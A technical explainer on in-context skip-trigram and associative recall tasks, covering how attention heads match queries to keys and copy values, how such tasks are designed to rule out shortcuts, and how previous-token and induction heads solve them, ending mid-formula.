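# In-context skip-trigram tasks: testing how transformers match queries to keys and retrieve values

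## What an in-context skip-trigram is

An in-context skip-trigram task is a small artificial test for transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. The network receives a few pairs of items, then the first item of one pair again, and has to produce that item's partner. For the sequence "fig 7, plum 3, fig → ?" the right output is 7. The pairings can change between sequences, so for "fig 3, plum 9, fig → ?" the right output is 3. The network therefore can't learn a fixed partner for "fig" during training. It can only learn to find the earlier "fig" in the current sequence and output the item that came after it.

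In each pair, the first item is the cue and the second is the answer. The cue that reappears at the end of the sequence is the query token. Getting from the query token to the answer takes two operations. Matching finds the position that holds the right pair, and retrieval turns the contents of that position into the right output. If a network wrongly outputs 3 for the first sequence, its accuracy score doesn't show whether it selected the plum pair or found the 7 but converted it into the wrong output.

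Researchers use such a simple task because in ordinary text it is unclear how a model arrived at a correct word. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, give the example "Granny Susie comes tomorrow. I love Granny", where "Susie" is a natural next word. A language model might produce it by finding the earlier "Granny" and copying the name that followed, or it might rely on an association between "Granny" and "Susie" learned in training, without using the first sentence.

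### Inside one attention head

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Leaving out the commas, the first example has five tokens: fig, 7, plum, 3, fig. For each token, the model looks up a learned vector, the embedding, which is the starting value of a running vector at that position. Every layer reads from these running vectors and adds its output to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls them the residual stream. At the end, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by an unembedding matrix to get one number per vocabulary token, its logit. A higher logit makes that token a more probable continuation.

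A transformer processes each position separately except in its attention heads, which move information from one position to another. Without them, the model would have to predict what follows the last "fig" from the word "fig" alone.

Write $x_i$ for the residual-stream vector at position $i$. A head has three learned matrices that it applies to these vectors. The first gives a query vector $q_i = W_Q x_i$, what the head looks for from position $i$. The second gives a key vector $k_j = W_K x_j$, what position $j$ offers for comparison, and the third a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$, what position $j$ passes on if the head attends to it. The head then computes

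$$s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j .$$

The first expression is the attention score. The second is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Its sum stops at $i$ because each position in a language model can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The third uses these weights to average the value vectors, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, writes the result back into the residual stream at position $i$. Many versions of the formula, including the one in *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023), divide the score by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Elhage and colleagues leave this factor out, which is harmless because the learned weights can absorb a constant.

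Suppose that at the last "fig" a head gives the 7 a score of 4 and the other four tokens a score of 0. The softmax then gives the 7 a weight of $e^4/(e^4+4)$, about 0.93. With a score of 2, the weight would be 0.65, and more than a third of the mixture would come from the wrong tokens. In a sequence of 100 tokens, with the others still at 0, even a score of 4 yields a weight of only about 0.36. The head matches correctly in all three cases, since the 7 has the highest score, but its output ranges from a nearly clean copy of the 7's value to a mixture that comes mostly from other tokens.

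Elhage and colleagues rewrite the head in a way that separates the two operations. Substituting the definitions of the query, key and value vectors into the formula gives

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

In the companion exercises on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where the paper was published, an attention head's four weight matrices reduce to two products. $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ is the core of the QK circuit and determines where the head attends. $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ is the core of the OV circuit and determines what an attended position contributes. Elhage and colleagues typically used 12 heads with 64-dimensional vectors, which gives a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Each product is then a 768 by 768 matrix of rank at most 64, so a single head can compare and carry only a small part of the information in the stream.

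For a head in the first layer, $x$ is simply an embedding, and one can multiply the circuits out all the way to the vocabulary. With $W_E$ for the embedding matrix and $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix, they become

$$W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_U W_{OV} W_E .$$

The QK and OV tables each have a row and a column for every token. The QK entry for "fig" and "7" is the score for an earlier "7" when the current token is "fig". The OV entry for "7" and "7" is the amount by which full attention to a "7" raises the logit of "7". With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues therefore compare the one-layer model to a giant pile of cards, since a person can read any single entry but can't keep all of them in mind.

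The derivation leaves out position, which also influences attention scores. It also covers only models without the feed-forward layers (MLPs) that ordinary transformers place between attention layers, an omission that Elhage and colleagues call a major weakness. In a later layer, $x$ also contains whatever earlier heads have written, so a score can depend on more than the tokens at the query and key positions.

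### Fixed and in-context pairings

Together, the QK and OV tables of a first-layer head describe patterns of three tokens. The current token B attends to an earlier token A, which raises the logit of a next token C. Elhage and colleagues named the pattern A … B → C a skip-trigram, after the "skip-gram" of earlier research on word embeddings. One of their examples is "Israel … K → nes". Israel's parliament is the Knesset, and the model's vocabulary breaks that word into pieces. The head has a large QK entry that makes "K" attend to "Israel", and a large OV entry by which "Israel" promotes "nes".

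This is a fixed skip-trigram because training has stored both entries in the weights, where they are the same in every text. The other tokens in a text compete for the head's attention, so they affect how strongly it promotes "nes", but they cannot change which continuation "Israel" promotes through this head. Many fixed skip-trigrams repeat the earlier token, in the form A … B → A. By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mostly did this kind of copying. Elhage and colleagues regard it as a very primitive form of in-context learning, since the model can only copy a word that the text has supplied. The weights still determine which words "B" will attend to.

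An in-context skip-trigram takes its answer from a pairing in the current sequence. In general form the sequence is

$$c_1\, a_1\, c_2\, a_2 \ldots c_n\, a_n\, c_m \;\to\; a_m ,$$

with cues $c$ and answers $a$, and with a new assignment of answers to cues each time. Seen from the last position, "fig 7 … fig → 7" has the outline of a fixed skip-trigram that copies: 7 is the earlier token, "fig" the current one, 7 the next. But a stored entry that made "fig" attend to "7" would help in this sequence and do damage in "fig 3, plum 7, fig → ?". What singles out the right 7 is that it came directly after a "fig", and the embedding of "7" contains no trace of its neighbours. Some earlier part of the network has to bring that information to the position of the 7, where a later head, an induction head, can use it.

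The same network can copy an answer from its context or recall it from training, and its accuracy on the training data need not show which it is doing. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer on images of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed two characters with their labels, then another image of one of them for the network to label. Here the labels stayed the same throughout training, so the network could achieve perfect accuracy either by copying the label from the context or by memorizing 12,800 labels.

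To tell the two apart, Singh and colleagues swapped the labels at test time. Suppose character X had label 24 in training and character Y had 25. The test sequence pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, then shows X again. An answer of 25 means the network used the context, and 24 means it used the label from training. Earlier in training the network mostly used the context, but by the end it always gave the label from training.

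The late network still used the context. When Singh and colleagues removed the right label from the sequence, performance was barely above chance. When they left the label in but attached it to the wrong character, accuracy was 98.7 percent, against 50 percent for guessing. The second-layer heads had become "skip-trigram-copiers", which attended from the final character to the label it had carried in training, wherever that label now stood, and copied it to the output. This is awkward for anyone who studies attention patterns, because on an ordinary training sequence attention lands on the correct label and the output is correct, even though the pairing between character and label comes from the weights. The source of the pairing shows only on an input where the pairings in the context and the weights differ.

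### Keys, values and probes

The words "key" and "value" each have two meanings in this field, which causes confusion. Most papers call "fig" a key and "7" its value, as in a programming language's dictionary. But in attention, every position has both a key vector and a value vector, including the query token's position. When an induction head solves the task, the key vector that best matches the query is at the position of the 7, which most papers call the value. Calling the items "cue" and "answer" reserves "key" and "value" for the vectors.

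The other word, "probe", can suggest a probing classifier, which *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines as a second model. A researcher runs inputs through the network under study, records its internal vectors at some layer, and trains the classifier to predict a property from them. In the fig example, the property might be "the token before this one was fig", and the classifier would try to predict it from the vector at the 7. Success would show that the vector contains this information but not that the network uses it, which Belinkov counts among the method's main limitations. A complex classifier can also score well by memorising its training examples, so a high score may be due more to the classifier than to the network.

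A recall task can serve as a probe in a looser sense, without a second model. The researcher designs the inputs and looks at the network's own outputs. This approach has the opposite weakness, because a correct answer on well-designed inputs shows that the network used the pairing, but not where the pairing is inside the network or which components handled it.

### Names and origin

"In-context skip-trigram" does not appear to be an established name in the literature, but it is a convenient description because it relates the task to the fixed pattern it resembles. Elhage and Singh use "skip-trigram" on its own to mean that fixed, stored pattern. Papers on the task itself mostly call it associative recall, match-and-copy or key-value retrieval.

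Associative recall is the oldest of these. Arora and colleagues trace the idea to psychological models of human association and to early network memories, including one by Willshaw and colleagues in 1969 and the Hopfield network of 1982, which retrieves stored patterns by their content. Its use as a test for trained neural networks goes back to *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014), which describes a network that could write to and read from an external memory. The network was shown a list of two to six items, each made of three random six-bit vectors. It was then shown one item again and had to produce the next one on the list. An item in the middle of the list is both the answer to the item before it and the cue for the item after it, so the list isn't divided into pairs.

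The network with external memory got its error close to zero within about 30,000 sequences, while an LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time, had not done so after a million. Graves and colleagues inspected the memory and found that, on receiving the query, the network looked up the matching location by content and then shifted one place along to read the next item. This procedure predates the transformer by three years.

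The version with pairs dates back at least to *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (Ba et al., 2016), which gave recurrent networks strings such as "c9k8j3f1??c", for which the right output is 9. Ba and colleagues used a rapidly changing weight matrix as the network's short-term memory. They showed that reading from this matrix amounts to attending to past states, with each state weighted by its scalar product with the current one and older states fading. This is close to the attention formula above without the softmax. With 20 recurrent units, their network made errors on 1.81 percent of strings, compared with 60.81 percent for an LSTM.

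Arora and colleagues made the task a more discriminating test of alternatives to the transformer by putting several queries into one sequence. After "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2", the model receives A, C, F, E and B and has to answer 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. Their motivation came from word pairs in real text that recur within a passage but are too rare in training for a model to have memorised. The tokens completing such pairs made up 6.4 percent of a large text collection but accounted for 82 percent of the average gap in prediction quality between attention and the attention-free designs they tested. Designers of new architectures still use the name "associative recall". *Direct access attention* (2026), for example, includes "in-context associative recall" over 512 entities, with new pairings in every trial.

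Gonon and colleagues prefer the term match-and-copy, which names the two operations. In their version, the tokens are random vectors. The query correlates with exactly one vector in the context, and the target is a noisy transformation of the vector that follows the match. They describe the 2014 task as essentially the same but with discrete tokens, and they distinguish both from later versions with pairs, where each sequence has a new mapping from cues to answers.

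The task is usually called key-value retrieval when it is given to a pretrained language model and the pairs are readable text. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), the prompt lists pairs in JSON, a common data format. Every cue and answer is a long random identifier, and the model has to return the answer paired with a given cue. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) uses a dictionary of eight pairs followed by a question such as "What is the value of mango?" The cue is no longer the last token in the prompt, and the model has to identify which item to look up from the wording of the question.

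The most similar name is "in-context n-grams", as in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025). An n-gram is a run of n adjacent tokens. In that task, the model has to infer from the current sequence how likely each token is to follow the ones just before it. This requires counting many occurrences, whereas a model doing the skip-trigram task has only one occurrence of "fig 7" to use.

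## Designing the task so that only recall can solve it

Even when a pair such as "fig 7" appears only once, a model often has an easier way to answer than finding that pair and copying its second half. If the queried pair always came last in the list, for example, the model could score perfectly by copying the final answer without comparing any cues. A high score is therefore evidence of matching only if the researcher has built the sequences so that nothing else in them could have produced it.

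### Building the sequence

When the cue and the answer are separate tokens, as in the fig example, the network first has to join them at one position. *Direct access attention* removes this step by giving each position the embeddings of the last two tokens side by side. The position of the 7 then holds both the cue and the answer from the start, so a single layer can solve the task. This suits the paper's comparison of how many pairs different mechanisms can keep distinct, but a test of whether a network can join the cue and the answer itself has to leave them separate.

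Cues and answers can come from separate vocabularies or a shared one. With separate vocabularies, such as fruits and digits, the model can tell which tokens could be answers before it has matched anything. If the context contains only one pair surrounded by filler words, the only digit is the answer and the model can ignore the cue. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (Zhou, 2026) draws cues, answers and filler from one vocabulary. A filler token can then be identical to a cue, so a special marker token precedes every pair and another precedes the query. The markers keep the right answer unambiguous, but the model can also use them to locate the candidates.

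When cues are longer than one token, the model may need to match only part of each cue. If every cue ends in a different token, for example, matching the last token is enough. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (Rochau, 2026) prevents this by making cues overlap. One cue might be "red fig" and another "red fig jam". When the query begins with "red fig", the model needs the next token to tell which cue it is, and a padding token there means it is the shorter one.

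Most versions repeat the cue exactly, whereas ordinary text often refers back to something in different words. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) measured how much the exact wording matters by taking trivia questions with a supporting passage and substituting a different answer in the passage. A language model with standard softmax attention gave the substituted answer 16.4 percent of the time when prompted with the original question, and 73.8 percent of the time when prompted with the four words that preceded the answer in the passage. A high score with exact cues is therefore weak evidence that a model will find the same answer from a paraphrase.

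The wording also affected the comparison between architectures. Lindqvist and Orvieto ran the same test on a model with linear attention, which uses less compute and adds all pairs into a fixed-size memory. It scored 14.4 percent with the question and 60.3 percent with the four words, so it trailed by 2 points with one wording and by more than 13 with the other.

### Multi-query associative recall

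The version with several queries, which Arora and colleagues named multi-query associative recall (MQAR), has become a common test for new architectures. The formal definition takes a sequence $x_0, \ldots, x_{N-1}$ of tokens from a vocabulary $C$ and sets the following task:

$$\text{for every } 1 \le i < N: \quad \text{if } x_j = x_i \text{ for some } j < i, \text{ output } x_{j+1}.$$

Any repeated token is thus a query, wherever it stands. The definition doesn't settle which earlier occurrence counts if there are several with different successors, but the procedure for generating the data avoids the problem:

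1. Split the vocabulary into two halves, one for cues and one for answers, and pair every cue with a random answer.
2. Choose $D$ of these pairs and write them at the start of the sequence, where they fill the first $2D$ positions.
3. Place each of the $D$ cues once more at a later position, with the distance from its first occurrence drawn from a power law.

The power law makes short distances more frequent than long ones, as they are for repeated word pairs in real text.

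Arora and colleagues introduced MQAR because earlier tests had given misleading results. Those tests had a single query at a fixed position and a vocabulary of at most 40 tokens. Gated convolutions, which are attention-free networks that combine positions using weights fixed in training, solved them perfectly at most sequence lengths but still lagged behind attention on real text. A fixed filter must handle every distance that might separate a query from its matching key-value pair. A sequence with one query involves only one such distance, while an MQAR sequence involves many at once.

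With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, two-layer attention networks of width 64 solved the new task, MQAR, at every length from 64 to 512 tokens. But gated convolution networks exceeded 90 percent accuracy only when their width was at least the sequence length.

A low score on MQAR can also mean that the model has run out of memory, even if it has learned to match queries to keys. Zhou notes that storing $n$ pairs takes at least $n \log_2 V$ bits when there are $V$ possible answers. Eight pairs with 64 possible answers need only 48 bits, but the requirement grows with every pair, while the memory of linear attention stays the same size. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's experiments, softmax attention solved every MQAR setting, while simple linear attention recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers in its memory.

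But memory wasn't the main limit in their language models. A single layer with as much memory as one language-model layer recalled 3,442 of 4,096 pairs after training on the task itself. Language models built from such layers still had trouble repeating rare word pairs from far back in a text. Repeating sentences within the texts used for the last fifth of training helped, even though the total amount of training stayed the same. The same architecture can therefore pass or fail a recall test depending on what it was trained to do.

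### What guessing scores

Suppose each sequence has 8 pairs, each with a different answer, out of 64 possible answers. A model that ignores the context is right 1.6 percent of the time. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. A probability of 1/64 gives a loss of $\ln 64 = 4.16$. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the eight answers in the context has an accuracy of 12.5 percent and a loss of $\ln 8 = 2.08$.

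If the loss levels off at 2.08 during training, the likely explanation is that the model has narrowed the choice to the eight candidates but does not match the query token to its pair. The loss alone can't establish this. Because 64 is the square of 8, a model that answered half of all sequences perfectly and guessed blindly on the rest would also average 2.08. Accuracy separates the two cases:

| Strategy | Accuracy | Loss |
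|---|---|---|
| Guess among all 64 answers | 1.6% | 4.16 |
| Guess among the 8 answers in the context | 12.5% | 2.08 |
| Match in half of the sequences, guess among all 64 in the rest | 50.8% | 2.08 |
| Match in every sequence | 100% | 0 |

A more direct check is to add up the probability the model gives to the eight candidates. The total is 12.5 percent for a blind guess and close to 100 percent for a model on the second plateau.

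The figures shift slightly if answers can repeat within a sequence, as they can in Zhou's version. Copying the answer from a random pair then scores 13.9 percent, because a wrong pair sometimes holds the right answer. The two kinds of guessing are easy to distinguish only if there are many more possible answers than pairs. In the largest setting of *Direct access attention*, with 512 pairs and 512 entities, both score well under 1 percent.

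### Shortcuts and their controls

Some shortcuts score far above these levels. One is memorising the pairings, which doesn't help if every sequence uses new ones, but the network may still memorise the cues. Gonon and colleagues point out that, with a fixed set of cues, a network can learn a form of match-and-copy that only those tokens trigger. Testing the model on new cues exposes this. The new cues should have appeared in training in another role, such as filler. Otherwise, the model may fail just because their embeddings are untrained.

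Another shortcut is recency. A model that copies from the last few tokens will do well if the queried pair is usually nearby. *Direct access attention* puts 64 filler tokens between the pairs and the questions, drawn from the same vocabulary so that the model can't recognise them as filler. The control is a network whose attention reaches only seven tokens back. It performed at chance, which shows that the tokens near a question don't reveal its answer.

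MQAR offers less protection because its power law places many queries close to their pairs. Arora and colleagues found that attention restricted to a 32-token window performed well with up to 16 pairs, the most that fit in the window. An overall MQAR score can therefore include much short-range copying, so accuracy is worth reporting separately for each distance between query and pair.

Asking several questions in one sequence also lets a model guess by elimination. Suppose a sequence queries each of eight cues once and shows the right answer after each question. A model that picks any unused answer is right with probability 1/8 on the first question, 1/7 on the second, and 1 on the last. It averages 34 percent without matching anything. *Direct access attention* therefore draws its questions with replacement, so that a cue can come up twice. The model could then copy the answer to a repeated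 question from a few tokens earlier, so the paper also hides the right answers behind a mask token.

Hiding the answers is enough to prevent elimination, because a model that can't see which answers have been used goes back to guessing with 12.5 percent accuracy. *Triadic Linear Attention* (Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of layout, listing up to 4,096 pairs and then repeating all the cues in random order without the answers.

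A model can also use position to guess the answer if some places in the list hold the queried pair more often than others. Choosing the queried pair at random prevents this, but an average score can still hide a model's preference for certain positions. For example, a model that recalls only the last four of eight pairs, and guesses among the other four answers when the query concerns an earlier pair, scores 62.5 percent. That might look like moderately good recall of the whole list. Zhou's definition of recall excludes such a model by requiring a minimum accuracy for every pair.

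Finally, the target may stand out for reasons unrelated to the query. Gonon and colleagues give the example of single-location regression, an earlier task in which the relevant vector has a different mean from the rest. A network can learn to find the vector by its mean, without comparing it with a query. A marker next to the queried pair would allow the same shortcut in a task with tokens.

The control keeps the context fixed and changes only the query token. The correct answer is 7 for "fig 7, plum 3, fig" and 3 for "fig 7, plum 3, plum", so a model that gets both right must have used the last token. A model that chooses a value only by position or recency gets one of them wrong. However, a model that has memorised the pairs "fig 7" and "plum 3" also passes, so this control doesn't rule out memorisation.

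### Gaussian Match-and-Copy

Gonon and colleagues designed Gaussian Match-and-Copy so that the query's correlation with one earlier vector is the only clue to the answer. Each sequence has $T$ context vectors $e_1, \ldots, e_T$ with $d$ coordinates each, drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero. A position $m$, chosen uniformly from 1 to $T-1$, is the match. The query $e$ and the target $v$ are

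$$e = C e_m + \xi, \qquad v = W_V\, e_{m+1} + \varepsilon,$$

where $C$ and $W_V$ are fixed matrices and $\xi$ and $\varepsilon$ are random noise. The network sees the context and the query and has to predict $v$. In token terms, $e_m$ is the cue, $e_{m+1}$ the answer, and $e$ an imprecise repetition of the cue.

In the experiments, $C$ is the identity matrix divided by $c^2$, with $c$ between 1.1 and 1.3. Each coordinate of the query then has a correlation of 0.83 to 0.59 with the same coordinate of the match. The noise $\xi$ is scaled so that the query has the same distribution as every context vector.

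None of the shortcuts above works here. The match and its successor are independent, so there is no pairing to memorise, and the match can be at any position. It also has the same mean and variance as its neighbours, so it can only be identified by comparing it with the query. A scalar product is enough for this comparison. With Gonon and colleagues' scaling, the scalar product of the query and the match averages $1/c^2$, which is 0.83 in the easiest setting. For any other context vector, it averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.25 for $d = 16$. A larger $c$ brings the match's average closer to zero, and a longer context makes it more likely that another vector scores highly by chance. Gonon and colleagues found that both changes made networks learn later and more gradually.

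Because the target is a vector, the loss is the mean squared error per coordinate, and the noise $\varepsilon$ sets a floor of 0.01. Guessing zero every time gives an error of about 1.01, and guessing the average of all the possible answers in a context of 8 vectors gives about 0.87, which corresponds to the 12.5 percent plateau in the task with tokens.

#### Attention heads and the drop in loss

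Transformers trained on the task plateau at first, then improve abruptly and approach the noise floor. Gonon and colleagues tracked three scores for every head during training. The previous-token score is the average attention weight from each position to the one before it. A high value indicates a previous-token head, which can copy information about each cue to the position of its answer. The other two scores measure induction. One is the attention weight from the query to position $m+1$, where the answer is. The other is measured on a series of vectors shown twice in a row, and is the average attention weight from each repeated vector to the vector that followed its first occurrence.

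All three scores started near the values for uniform attention and rose close to 1 just as the loss fell. In a two-layer network with nine heads per layer, no head stood out at step 120. By step 200, first-layer heads had high previous-token scores and second-layer heads had high induction scores.

The pattern held across two transformer designs, contexts of up to 1,024 vectors and depths of 2 to 32 layers. Networks failed under some training settings, but every network that solved the task had high previous-token and induction scores. One-layer networks never solved it. This is good evidence that previous-token and induction heads accompany success on the task. Attention weights alone can't establish that these heads cause the improvement. Testing that requires intervening on the internal vectors.

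#### Transfer to handwritten characters

Gonon and colleagues tested whether the heads had learned something specific to Gaussian vectors by moving a trained network to Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. They froze the attention and feed-forward layers and trained only new input and output layers. Each sequence showed two labelled characters and then one of them again, as in Singh and colleagues' sequences, but the labels, from 1 to 5, changed between sequences. None of the 100 test characters were among the 50 training characters.

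The network reached 99 percent accuracy on the new characters, where guessing between the two labels in the context would give 50 percent. It reached 90 percent with about a third of the computation an identical network needed when trained from scratch. The new layers process each position separately, so the frozen heads must have carried the labels from one position to another. It is less clear how much the new layers helped by presenting the images in a convenient form, and a frozen network with untrained heads would be a useful comparison.

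#### Networks without attention

Gonon and colleagues also trained four networks without attention, with roughly the same number of parameters and the same computation per prediction as the transformers. In one of the easiest settings, with 8 context vectors, transformers reached the noise floor of 0.01 within 2,000 steps. After 20,000 steps, the best alternative, a state-space model called S4, was still at about 0.05. H3 and Hyena stayed above 0.1, even though their designers built them to do well on associative recall. A GRU, a conventional recurrent network, ended between 0.2 and 0.4.

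All four are far below the 0.87 that comes from averaging the candidates, so they must have extracted a good deal of information about which vector matched, but they lacked the precision to recover its successor cleanly. Pass-or-fail scoring would not distinguish this partial success from averaging the candidates.

#### When training leads to a sharp match

Even in this task, a head can reach low error without matching. If the target happens to equal a weighted average of the wrong candidates, a head that computes this average has no error on that sequence. Gonon and colleagues prove a theorem about when training leads to a sharp match instead.

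The theorem concerns a simpler setting without noise, in which the query equals the match and the target equals its successor. The first layer is a fixed, perfect previous-token head, and the value weights are also fixed. Training changes only the product of the key and query weights, a matrix $W$. The head gives position $t$ the score $e_t^\top W e$ and, with the resulting softmax weight, copies the vector that follows. The margin

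$$(e_m - e_t)^\top W e$$

is the amount by which the match outscores a wrong position $t$. Among all matrices with margins of at least 1 for every wrong position in every training sequence, let $\hat W$ be the smallest, as measured by the sum of its squared entries. This is the max-margin solution, familiar from support vector machines.

Under the theorem's conditions, gradient descent turns $W$ towards the direction of $\hat W$, while the size of $W$ grows without limit:

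$$\frac{W(\tau)}{\|W(\tau)\|} \to \frac{\hat W}{\|\hat W\|}, \qquad \|W(\tau)\| \sim \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\hat W\| \ln \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the number of training steps. The smallest margins therefore grow like $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tau$, and the attention on the closest wrong positions shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\tau}$. In the limit all attention goes to the right position, but slowly, since reducing the stray attention tenfold takes about a hundred times as many steps.

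There are nine conditions. Four concern the data:

- Some matrix must give the match the highest score in every training sequence.
- The constraints that hold with equality at $\hat W$ must be linearly independent.
- No target may be a weighted average of the wrong candidates, which excludes the loophole above.
- Within each sequence, the differences between the wrong candidates and the target must all have positive scalar products with one another.

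Gonon and colleagues show that Gaussian data meet these conditions with high probability when the vectors have enough coordinates. Having $d \ge T-1$ is sufficient for the third condition.

The other five concern the training run, and the theorem assumes them. The error must go to zero, and the squared gradients must have a finite sum. The factors that weight each wrong position in the gradient must converge quickly enough. The interactions between the closest competitors must mostly not work against the max-margin direction, and the attention on all other wrong positions must become negligible by comparison.

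Squared error makes these extra conditions necessary. A gradient step can lower the match's score relative to a wrong one, because more weight on a wrong vector sometimes brings the average closer to the target. This can't happen with cross-entropy on the match position, where every gradient step raises the match's score relative to each wrong one.

The theorem thus describes how a successful run ends but doesn't show that training will succeed. It also takes the previous-token head as given, so it can't explain why both heads appear so abruptly in a full transformer. Gonon and colleagues checked the nine conditions on a 40,000-step run with eight sequences of four vectors, and the measurements were consistent with all of them. In other configurations, the cosine similarity between $W$ and $\hat W$ generally reached only 0.8 to 0.95. The team could not tell whether those runs were converging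 slowly or had settled on a different direction.

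## How attention can match the cue and fetch the answer

### One head, when each position holds a whole pair

If every position in the context already holds both a cue and its answer, a single attention head can do the whole lookup. For the fig example, give each token its own coordinate, so that $e(\text{fig})$ is a vector with a 1 in the coordinate for "fig" and 0 everywhere else. The three positions are then

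$$x_1 = \begin{pmatrix} e(\text{fig}) \\ e(7) \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x_2 = \begin{pmatrix} e(\text{plum}) \\ e(3) \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x_3 = \begin{pmatrix} e(\text{fig}) \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The last one holds the query token and an empty answer half. Two matrices solve the task:

$$W_{QK} = \beta \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & I \end{pmatrix}.$$

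The QK matrix compares only the cue halves. For the query at the last position, the fig pair scores $\beta$ and the plum pair scores 0. The OV matrix passes on only the answer halves, so the output contains far more of $e(7)$ than of $e(3)$, and the unembedding converts it into a prediction of 7. Neither matrix is specific to figs or sevens, so the same weights work for any pairing.

One flaw is that the last position also matches itself. With $\beta = 5$, the softmax gives the fig pair and the last position a weight of 0.498 each, and the plum pair 0.003. The answer half of the last position is empty, so the self-match adds no wrong answer, but it halves the strength of the right one. An extra coordinate that marks the query position, with a negative weight in the QK matrix, would remove the self-match.

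This version needs a coordinate for every item. In *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Do Function Evaluation (Sometimes)*, Strobl, Angluin and Frank (2025) use only four coordinates in total, however many items there are. They space the items evenly around the unit circle and represent each by its two coordinates. With four items, item 2 sits at (−1, 0). Its scalar product is 1 with itself, 0 with items 1 and 3, and −1 with item 0. Given the pairs 0→2, 2→3, 1→2 and 3→1 and the query 2, the head therefore selects the second pair and outputs (0, −1), which is item 3.

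Placing the items on a circle gives the match a smaller lead. With 100 items, neighbours on the circle have a scalar product of 0.998, against 1 for identical items. That gap is enough for the proof because it uses hard attention, an idealised rule that puts all the weight on the highest score and breaks ties in favour of the leftmost position. A softmax head would have to multiply its scores by about 2,500 to give the match a lead of 5. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of transformers with hand-written weights, describes a compromise that gives each item a random vector. If the number of coordinates grows with the logarithm of the number of items, a match can score at least 3/4 and everything else at most 1/4.

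Constructions like these prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Strobl and colleagues trained one-layer networks on 100 pairs with the cue and answer at the same position. With two coordinates per item, which is enough in theory, the best of five runs reached 8 percent accuracy. With eight coordinates, the best run reached 100 percent, but the average was 25 percent.

### Two heads, when the cue and the answer are separate tokens

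Now put the cue and the answer at adjacent positions, and compare two sequences:

- fig 7 plum 3 fig → 7
- plum 7 fig 3 fig → 3

In the first layer, the key vector at the 7 depends only on the token "7" and its position, which are the same in both sequences. The same is true of the 3. Whatever the weights, a first-layer head at the final "fig" therefore gives the 7 the same score in both sequences, and the 3 as well, so it can't pick the correct number in both. The head could attend to the earlier, matching "fig", but the value vector there contains only information about the token "fig" and its position.

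If "fig" always came first and "plum" second, the position of an answer would reveal its cue, and Strobl and colleagues show that one small layer is then enough. When cue and answer are adjacent tokens, a model has to join them only if the cues also vary in position.

The standard solution uses two heads in successive layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes them as a previous-token head followed by an induction head, which attends to the token that came after an earlier copy of the current one. We can divide each residual-stream vector into three parts: the current token $t_i$, an empty slot $u_i$, and the position $i$. A marker at position 0 starts the sequence.

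1. The previous-token head matches by position alone. One suitable score, from *The Transformer Cookbook*, is $\beta_1\,(2(i-1)j - j^2)$, which is highest at $j = i-1$ and lower by at least $\beta_1$ everywhere else.
2. Its OV circuit copies the token it attends to into the empty slot, so that $u_i \approx t_{i-1}$. The position of the 7 now holds "7" as its current token and "fig" as its previous one.
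3. At the final position, the induction head forms its query vector from the current token, "fig". It forms the key vectors from the slots that the first head filled, which gives the score $s_{ij} = \beta_2\, t_i \cdot u_j$.
4. Its OV circuit reads the current token at the attended position and raises that token's logit.

| Position | Token | Copied from the position before | Score from the final "fig" | Token passed on if attended to |
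|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | start marker | 0 | start marker |
| 1 | fig | start marker | 0 | fig |
| 2 | 7 | fig | $\beta_2$ | 7 |
| 3 | plum | 7 | 0 | plum |
| 4 | 3 | plum | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | fig | 3 | 0 | fig |

With $\beta_2 = 5$, the 7 gets a weight of 0.97. The final position no longer matches itself, because its key now contains the 3 before it. Without the start marker, the first "fig" could copy only itself and would become a second match.

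The matching key vector is therefore at the position of the 7. A researcher who compares the query vector at the last "fig" with the key vector at the first "fig" will get a score of 0 in this circuit. In a model that processes tokens from left to right, the joined pair couldn't be at the first "fig" anyway, because the 7 comes later.

The second head depends on how well the first one works. Substituting the first head's output into the second head's score gives

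$$s_{ij} = \beta_2 \sum_{l \le j} A^{(1)}_{jl}\; t_i \cdot t_l ,$$

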